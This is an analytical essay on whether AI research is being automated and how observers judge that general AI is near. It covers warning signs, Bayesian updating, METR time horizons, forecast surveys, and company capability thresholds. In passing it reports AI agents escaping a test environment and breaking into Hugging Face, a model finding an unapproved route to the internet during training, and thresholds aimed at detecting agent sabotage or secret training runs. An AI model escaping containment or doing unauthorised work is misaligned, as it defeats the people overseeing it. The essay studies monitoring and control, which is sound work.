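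The objection is weaker for AI research than for most other work. A great deal of AI research is programming, and many of its results are easy to check, such as whether a new design lowers a model's loss. Skill at well-specified tasks is therefore more useful here than in law or management, but it isn't enough on its own, as the agents in the July test showed.

Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop would keep improving. Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, and he compares a system that learns only from itself to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The searches in the previous section often stalled in a similar way. But research at the companies is not currently a closed loop, because thousands of people keep adding ideas. His argument counts much more against full automation than against AI continuing to speed up those people's work.

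### What researchers expect the companies to do

Twenty of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than those at universities did.

These numbers are weak evidence about researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, and people who worry about a subject are probably more willing to discuss it for an hour. Field and colleagues found some people through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through earlier participants' recommendations. Claude also helped sort the answers into categories. The interviews are more useful for the participants' reasons than for their votes. They took place just before the period when METR found an acceleration.

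The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 respondents thought companies would increasingly keep their best research systems for themselves. But in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

The most common reason participants gave for keeping a system private was that selling it would help competitors. Ten also mentioned the shortage of compute. Chips used to answer customers' questions can't be used for research at the same time, and one participant thought $100,000 of compute might produce research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A company could also train a large model, keep it, and sell only smaller, cheaper models that learned from it.

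By contrast, ten participants thought companies would have to release their systems to earn money and impress investors. A start-up founder said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that holding back a model is expensive. Seven thought a government might intervene, and one expected the FBI to raid any company that kept such a system to itself.

The three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic fit both views so far. Employees had used them while the public had only earlier ones, but this may turn out to be a delay of a few months, which is normal while a company tests a new model. As research speeds up, a delay of the same length leaves the public further behind. If a company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, a model it has used privately for six months is ahead of the public ones by what used to be a year of progress.

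Participants disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits on AI research. Almost all of them wanted the companies to disclose more about what their systems can do.

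## How observers judge whether general AI is near

Even if companies disclosed far more about their systems, people might still disagree about whether general AI is near. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that this disagreement will continue until somebody has built it. He expects no earlier result to serve as a "fire alarm", his term for a result that would convince everyone that it is time to act.

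### Why there might be no alarm

The name comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. When two actors sat with a student and pretended not to care, only 10% did. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people are afraid of looking silly and mistake each other's pretended calm for real calm. He thinks smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows the others hear it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

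He expects AI to produce plenty of smoke but no alarm, for four main reasons:

1. Inventions can look distant even to their inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.
2. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed group knows, and almost everyone else knows less.
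3. Researchers judge the remaining difficulty by today's tools. A student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier, but an expert's own work always feels hard, because she has moved on to harder problems.
4. People can explain away any impressive result. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

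The historical cases are the weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument. He chose inventions that worked, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. The two cases, like Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, show only that people can misjudge how far off an invention is.

Yudkowsky's story about a conference panel is more persuasive. Several famous researchers had agreed that general AI was very far off, so he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other named a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. People who struggle with that question have little basis for saying what AI can't do within twenty years. However, this is only one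 anecdote, and it comes from Yudkowsky himself.

### Concern that grows without one

Katja Grace (2021), who also runs large surveys of AI researchers, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but doubts that real fire alarms work the way he describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or giving a university an excuse to order everyone out.

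In her view, people usually respond to danger gradually. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, somebody else goes to look, and each person becomes more or less worried depending on what the others report. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. She gives several examples of concern that grew without an agreed signal:

- A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence for their theory, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.
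- The Asilomar conference on DNA experiments grew out of the worries of a few biologists, whom other scientists opposed to the end.
- People never agreed on how dangerous Covid was, but many took great care to avoid it.

Nuclear weapons come closest to having had an alarm, which was the bombing of Hiroshima. But Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

These examples are evidence against the claim that people will be paralysed, but they don't show that concern grows fast enough. The ozone layer thinned over decades, so people had time to argue about it. Covid spread in weeks, and many governments reacted late. Grace says the usual process does not look obviously adequate for AI. How reassuring her reply is therefore depends on how far ahead of the event the signs appear.

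The events of 2026 fit parts of both accounts. In September the head of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and critics asked for his definition, so even this announcement did not work as an alarm. But in the same month OpenAI abandoned a planned release over safety concerns, although experts were still arguing about what the Hugging Face break-in had shown.

Grace also makes a practical point missing from Yudkowsky's argument, that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides beforehand how much smoke should set one off, and everyone else learns to leave when it rings. An alarm for general AI would need the same preparation, starting with a list of signs.

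### Choosing early warning signs

An early warning sign is an observable result that makes the near arrival of general AI more probable. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to choose such signs, which they name after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air:

1. Researchers ask experts from many fields what current AI systems cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. They ask each expert only about what she knows, so a machine-learning engineer describes the faults of her own methods and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Nobody has to guess a date.
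2. The experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes further progress on B possible.
3. They look for milestones with many arrows leading out, or for a bottleneck that blocks the way to something important. These are the canaries.

The map is a useful addition because most surveys ask when something will happen, and readers can't tell from the answers why experts disagree or what would change their minds.

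Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically relevant work. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience, and found three canaries:

- Variable binding: representing a pattern such as "x gave y to z" separately from the particular people and things that fill it. They expected this to unlock grammar, mathematical reasoning and the formation of concepts.
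- Flexible memory: storing knowledge, recognising when it applies and revising it. They expected this to unlock continual learning.
- Positing unobservables: using ideas that nobody can see in a picture, such as a number or somebody's intention.

They drew this map by themselves instead of having a group of experts argue over it, and they call it far from definitive.

The number of canaries that have since appeared depends partly on interpretation. Models now write grammatically and solve nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, so they have two of the abilities that variable binding was supposed to unlock. But hardly anyone could say when variable binding itself appeared, because it occurs inside a network and isn't a result that observers can check. Astra's success at games whose rules and goals it had to infer is decent evidence for the third canary, at least in small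 artificial worlds. Flexible memory is the clearest gap, since models can keep notes but normally stop learning once training ends.

Signs that outsiders can check would be more useful. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. This would put the company about halfway to the second sign if "led" means the same as "substantially automated". It may not, so it would be better to define the terms before the result comes in.

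Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch too many signs than miss an important one. They admit that a good map could help developers by showing them which problems to solve first, and that the advance behind one sign might lead to the rest so quickly that it gives almost no warning.

### How far one sign should move an estimate

A warning sign can be evidence that general AI is near without proving it. How much the sign should change an observer's estimate depends on how much more likely it is to appear if general AI is near than if it is not.

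Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that general AI will arrive within three years. She decides that a certain sign, say an AI system finishing a month-long software project, has a probability of 0.8 of appearing this year if general AI is that near and 0.4 if it isn't. The sign appears. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be:

P(near | sign) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 18%

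So her estimate nearly doubles, but she should still think general AI is probably not near. An impressive result can justify more worry even when general AI is still unlikely to arrive soon.

The same calculation is easier with odds. She starts at 1 to 9. The sign is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 times as likely if general AI is near as if it isn't, and multiplying her odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 2 to 9. If the sign fails to appear, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or a third, and her odds should drop to 1 to 27, a probability of 3.6%. The sign's absence is stronger evidence than its presence in this example, so a sceptic who points out what AI still can't do may have a better argument than an enthusiast who cites a new record.

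A second sign with a ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 4 to 9 (31%), and a third would raise them to 8 to 9 (47%). This calculation works only if the signs are independent. If one new model breaks three benchmark records in a week, the records mostly reflect the same improvement, and counting each in full would make general AI seem much nearer than the evidence justifies.

All these probabilities are guesses, and careful people could choose different ones. But someone who writes hers down before the result arrives can't easily dismiss the result or overreact to it. If they had done this, many people who were surprised by Deep Blue would have discovered that they had given chess too high a ratio.

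### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon comes closest to a direct measurement. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, which looks roughly like this:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon.

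METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but this change is small compared with the rise of more than two hundredfold since GPT-4.

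An employer can't give a model with a 16-hour horizon two days of work and expect to get it back finished. If k is 1, a realistic value, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. These shorter limits matter more where mistakes are expensive.

The trend depends on the period. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's January figures give 89 days since 2024, and in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, the UK's AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If we start from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, the models would reach it at these times:

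| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 |

METR can't follow the trend that far. It says its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks are long enough. Making more is slow and expensive, because skilled people have to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. At four months per doubling, models should have reached 40 hours, a working week, around August 2026, but METR had no reliable way to check. In June it had already described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

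So the best measure available to outsiders stopped working just as its results became most interesting. It also covers only part of general AI, because its tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined and easy to score. A month-long time horizon would be strong evidence that AI could automate much of the engineering in AI research, but weaker evidence that it could run a school.

### Surveys, panels and crowds

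People have been forecasting general AI for longer than they have been measuring it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) trace the forecasts back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London. They also surveyed people at three AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). It published the panel's latest predicted dates in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The website Metaculus lets anyone make a forecast and combines the results.

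Each forecast in the table is the date by which the typical respondent saw a 50% chance. The Metaculus figure comes from the site's question list of 26 July 2026.

| Year | Who answered | What has to exist | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's audience | Roughly human-level AI | Most said 50 years or more | 50+ |
| 2012 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 28 |
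| 2016 | AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2018 | People at AI conferences | One system that can do 90% of paid tasks | 2051 | 33 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
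| 2026 | Metaculus users | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | October 2032 | 6 |

The last two forecasts are 18 years apart but don't necessarily conflict. The Metaculus tests include exam questions, programming problems, the assembly of a model car and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. A system could pass all of them and still be a worse lawyer than the best tenth of lawyers. Metaculus's forecast for "weakly general AI", which has easier tests, was August 2028.

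The institute's date is also less certain than it sounds. The experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is their median date only if that happens. If we treat the panel as a single forecaster, this means a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. The two groups' dates are close, but Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier tournament in which experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of structured discussion.

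Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on how the questions are worded. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI expected every kind of system in the survey sooner than people at two broader AI conferences did. More than 40% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from groups interested in AGI, and these groups gave the earliest dates. In Toby Walsh's survey, two groups of experts gave 2065 and 2061, while non-expert readers of an article about a poker-playing program gave 2039. The readers' date is now closer to what many forecasters expect, but it may still be wrong.

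So far, almost none of these forecasts could be properly tested. In 1972, most of Michie's audience expected human-level AI to take at least fifty years, and by most definitions they were right, since nobody had built it by 2022. In 2018, respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected that to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year date has passed, but nobody can check the forecast because there is no agreed list of these tasks.

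Critics often say that general AI is always twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of limited data in which older predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. The gaps in the table vary too much to fit that pattern well. A constant gap is also not always a mistake. If an invention had a 5% chance of arriving each year, an honest forecaster would say every year until it arrived that the expected wait was twenty years.

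When a forecast keeps moving in one direction, it suggests that forecasters have been reacting too little to news, because a forecaster who can predict that next year's news will make her date earlier should move it now. The forecast date for general AI in surveys of AI researchers moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and the Metaculus date moved from around 2070 in 2020 to around 2033 in early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel substantially underestimates progress. The experts could be too cautious about benchmarks and still be about right on general AI, if doing well on benchmarks turns out to be easier than building general AI.

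### Multiplying ten steps

Another approach is to break the arrival of general AI into steps and estimate each one. The best-known attempt reaches a very sceptical answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered it in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They estimate the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to mean under $25 an hour:

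| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new work faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
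| Problems caused by AI do not delay it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The usual objection is that the steps are correlated, so multiplying separate probabilities would give too low an answer. If running costs fell that far, companies would want many more chips, so the third and fifth steps would tend to happen together.

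This is mathematically mistaken. The chance of A and B is always P(A) × P(B | A), whether or not A and B are correlated. P(B | A) is the chance of B once A has happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use conditional probabilities throughout. They say their estimate for chip production would be far below 46% if it didn't assume the earlier steps had happened.

But conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. To judge the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world that already has cheap robots and cheap AI with human-level skills that learns faster than people. Investors in that world would be desperate to build chip factories, and AI could help design them. A forecaster can easily forget this and give a probability better suited to today's world. Small errors of this kind compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose we replace each of the ten probabilities with its square root,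 so that 16% becomes 40%, 60% becomes 77% and 90% becomes 95%. None of the new figures looks absurd, but the result is 6.3%, about sixteen times as high as the original.

The definition matters even more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their target is much harder than expensive superhuman AGI. A system that outdid a company's best researchers, but cost $1,000 an hour and involved no robots, could be enough to start an intelligence explosion or lead to a loss of control. It would still fail their third and fourth steps, which cover cost and robots. They put the chance that the algorithms will be invented at 60%, but a reader who sees only "<1%" could easily think they consider every kind of general AI a fantasy.

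Other structured models give very different answers. Sarma and colleagues describe one by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated in 2020 when developers could afford the computation they need, based on various comparisons with the brain. Her median was around 2050, and versions with newer data give about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, so a modest change in that assumption can move the date by decades. Breaking a forecast into parts helps show where people disagree, but it doesn't make the guesses better.

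### What only the companies can see

All these methods rely mainly on public information, but the most important models may be private. METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research included three models that the public could not use. Outsiders usually can't see unpublished methods or failed training runs either. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI companies own the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes. Most of what the public learns about that role comes from the companies' own staff.

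Time horizons can be used to estimate roughly how much more capable a company's private models are than public ones. If horizons double every four months, a company that is six months ahead has a horizon 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long as the public one. If the public horizon is 16 hours, the company's could be about 45 hours.

Secrecy also makes the absence of a sign weaker evidence that general AI is not near. The sign in the earlier example has a probability of 0.8 if general AI is near and 0.4 if it is not. If there is only a 50% chance that companies reveal it in time, an outsider sees it with probability 0.4 or 0.2. The ratio is still 2, so seeing the sign should still raise her estimate from 10% to 18%. But if she sees nothing, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.8, and her estimate should fall only to 7.7%, instead of the 3.6% it would fall to without secrecy. A sceptic who relies on the absence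 of public evidence therefore needs some reason to think that companies would have revealed the sign.

Even full access would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and have the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when general AI will come. Secrecy is also limited, because a company with a much better model will usually want to sell it, and its employees change jobs and talk to friends. A company could plausibly hide a lead of several months, but a ten-year lead would be very hard to hide.

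### Which evidence should count most

The most useful evidence is much more likely to appear if general AI is near than if it isn't, and is hard for an interested party to fake. By that standard, a reasonable ranking would be:

1. Measurements by outsiders who have seen a company's unreleased models and research records. METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast belongs here, though the company's redactions weaken it.
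2. Independent tests on long, unfamiliar work. Time horizons qualify up to about 16 hours. Failures count too, such as the two research projects by AI agents that the original authors rejected in July 2026.
3. A specific prediction that fails. If a sceptic says that a task is impossible before 2030 and a model does it next spring, her other predictions deserve less trust. The same goes for an enthusiast whose date passes without result.
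4. Benchmark records. One record should move an observer very little, because developers aim for high scores. A rise across many private tests deserves more weight.
5. Spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies that expected general AI soon would spend heavily, but so would companies that merely feared falling behind a competitor.
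6. Forecasts by experts and crowds. These are a sensible starting point for somebody who knows little about AI. Somebody who has already studied the evidence above should give them less weight, because the forecasters were mostly looking at the same evidence.
7. Announcements by company leaders. An executive who is raising money has reason to say that general AI is close whether or not it is, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An admission that hurts the company's interests is worth more.

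## When research becomes a concern

It takes much less evidence to justify studying a danger than to justify shutting down an industry. So there is no single moment at which research that could produce general AI becomes a concern. People can respond to it in four main ways, which differ greatly in cost:

- Study: researchers work out what could go wrong and what would help.
- Monitoring: somebody inside or outside a company watches what its models can do and what they are doing.
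- Added safeguards: the company restricts its models, for instance by cutting them off from the internet, or guards them better against theft.
- A halt: the company stops training or using certain models, or a government makes it stop.

### How much evidence each response needs

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the damage that a response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the response. The response is worth paying for if p × B is greater than C, so p has to be at least C/B. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The other figures here are also invented:

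| Response | Cost | Damage prevented if the danger is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Monitoring | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2% |
| Added safeguards | $20 billion | $400 billion | 5% |
| A halt | $300 billion | $800 billion | 38% |

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real should pay for safeguards but oppose a halt. Once the safeguards are in place, a halt would prevent only another $400 billion of damage, so she should support one only if she is at least 75% sure the danger is real.

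Different figures would give different thresholds. If the catastrophe is human extinction, B is so large that even a small probability could justify a halt, and MIRI's draft treaty relies on this reasoning. But studying the danger will nearly always require less evidence than any other response, so a sceptic who puts the danger at 2% can pay for research on it and vote against every proposed ban without contradiction.

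Monitoring takes more resources than study because it has to run all the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. There is some evidence that it works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed its records of the July break-in through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face.

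This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI built the system after the break-in and knew what had happened. Better evidence comes from September, when a model in training found a new way to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### The cost of waiting

Lead time is the time that adequate preparation takes once it has begun. Suppose it is ten years, and that general AI has a 2% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. One government starts preparing now and another waits five years:

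1. The first government is ready after 10 years. The chance that general AI has not arrived by then is 0.98^10, or 81.7%.
2. The second is ready after 15 years. The chance that general AI has not arrived by then is 0.98^15, or 73.9%.
3. The difference, 7.85%, is the chance that general AI arrives after the first government is ready but before the second is.

Even the first government has an 18.3% chance of being too late. Waiting raises this to 26.1%.

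For any yearly chance h, lead time L and wait w, the added chance of being too late is (1 − h)^L × [1 − (1 − h)^w]. It varies a lot:

| Yearly chance of arrival | Lead time | Wait | Too late even with an immediate start | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 years | 5 years | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 10 years | 5 years | 18.3% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 10 years | 5 years | 65.1% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 2 years | 1 year | 19.0% | 8.1% |
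| 50% | 10 years | 5 years | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Delaying a two-year programme by one year at a yearly chance of 10% does slightly more harm than delaying a ten-year programme by five years at 2%. Waiting adds so little harm in the last row only because the ten-year programme would almost certainly be too late anyway. A government in that position should look for precautions that take months.

The calculation also assumes that general AI arrives without useful warning. If some sign always appeared ten years beforehand, the second government could wait for the sign and lose nothing. So a preparation can safely wait only if it takes less time than the warning would give. Writing a rule about test environments might take weeks, so it could wait for a clear sign. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) says that protecting a model from the best-funded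 hackers takes years of work, and that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Nobody knows of a sign that reliably comes two years before general AI.

This is the best argument for acting before the evidence is clear. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, thinks now is the time to prepare.

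### What people learn while they wait

Waiting can also help, because people may learn that they were about to prepare for the wrong thing. Suppose the ten-year programme costs $10 billion, and there is a 50% chance that five more years of research would show it to be useless. Waiting then saves $5 billion on average. But it also adds a 7.85% chance of being caught unprepared, so it is worth it only if the programme would have prevented less than about $64 billion of damage ($5 billion / 0.0785).

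That is not much for a catastrophe. But if the programme had only a one in ten chance of preventing the damage, the catastrophe would have to cost about $640 billion to justify an early start. The result therefore depends heavily on whether anyone knows how to prepare, which was Andrew Ng's better objection in 2015.

People also learn more by waiting if somebody studies the problem in the meantime. OpenAI could test its monitoring on the July break-in only because it had kept records of what the agents did. Some preparations, such as better protection against hackers, would be useful however general AI is built, so there is less reason to delay them.

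A company that raises too many false alarms is likely to be ignored when the danger is real. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. Alarm can also lead to bad laws. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* that public anger about disruption from AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. But the institute sees this as a reason to prepare now, since politicians without a plan are more likely to adopt crude measures.

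### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Companies try to avoid arguing about each alarm by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability or acceleration at which a developer or a law requires added precautions. Anthropic's policy has one for automated research, and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article with a bot as its second author, explains the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two.

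The threshold is met only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling in pace and the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration. A company that doubled its pace by hiring twice as many people would not meet it. It is enough for Anthropic to expect the doubling, which is sensible because test scores show faster progress only after the company has done the research that caused it.

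In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its pace had not yet doubled. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed that threshold, although METR's own figure was 1.97, just below it. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by July. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that by November, Ajeya Cotra of METR had read her colleagues' later assessment and thought it looked as if the company had.

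Anthropic then changed its answer in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The last two statements are consistent because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's research.

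The 10 November statement deserves to be taken seriously because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant and METR could not publish the company's forecasts.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans more ambitious security research and regular tests of whether its models do what people intend. Another goal was to automate the search for ways around its safeguards and do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry,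 but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

METR's reviews have been useful even when METR agreed with Anthropic. METR also reviewed the company's February report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's argument alone.

A threshold is also weaker if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic updated two of its thresholds before publishing its August *Risk Report* (2026), according to the report's contents list. One was for automated research and the other for new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make these weapons, and now covers AI that can replace scarce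 human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help dangerous people but do not meet the new threshold.

A company may have good reasons to revise a vague rule once it knows more, but readers can't easily tell whether it has clarified the rule or made it more convenient for itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the whole August report but did not.

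### OpenAI's thresholds

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent better than human research scientists, or progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

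In September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If a day of the agents' work is worth anywhere near as much as a day of an engineer's, the company must be close to High or past it, but it might not be if the agents mostly do work that nobody would have paid for.

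OpenAI has already rated its model Astra Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, says the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, so a Critical rating can lead to restrictions instead of a lasting halt. By the time of the release, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

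In November OpenAI proposed limits that all the leading developers would share. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building a model beyond each limit. To pass the first, they would have to show they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which is e^L for a model with loss L. A model with a loss of 2.2 has a perplexity of about 9, so its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between nine equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to calculate but has the same weakness as loss. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in Greek, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step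 reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI would therefore combine it with other tests, which would have to measure most of what perplexity doesn't.

### Two thresholds that nobody owns

Clymer and colleagues wrote their thresholds after a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries, including researchers at Chinese universities. They define each threshold by what AI systems can do, not by which company built them.

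A company crosses Threshold One when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Proponents of this threshold say that by then the company should understand how its systems are trained and tested in enough detail to notice sabotage. It should also be able to detect agents using its computers for unauthorised work, such as a secret training run.

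By a rough calculation, Anthropic may already have crossed Threshold One. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, halving the researchers' speed would cut the pace of research to 68% (0.5^0.55), a loss of 32%. Laying off half of them might slow it about as much. METR's central guesses were that the pace had doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. If so, giving up AI would reduce the pace from 2 to 1.2, a loss of 40%. But METR would not have been surprised if the pace had risen to only 1.3 times its old level, in which case the loss would be about 18% and Anthropic would still be some way short of the threshold.

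Threshold Two is more demanding. AI agents cross it if they could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year. They must be able to do so with less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run, and with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. Catastrophic abilities are those that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross this threshold, because it may not improve that rapidly. If AI does cross it, they want developers to tell their governments promptly about any new catastrophic risks, and to have security good enough to stop both hackers and the models themselves from copying the software.

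They call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", because preparations have to be finished before anyone crosses a threshold. A company that waited until Threshold Two to start improving its security would be years late.

### The training pauses of 2026

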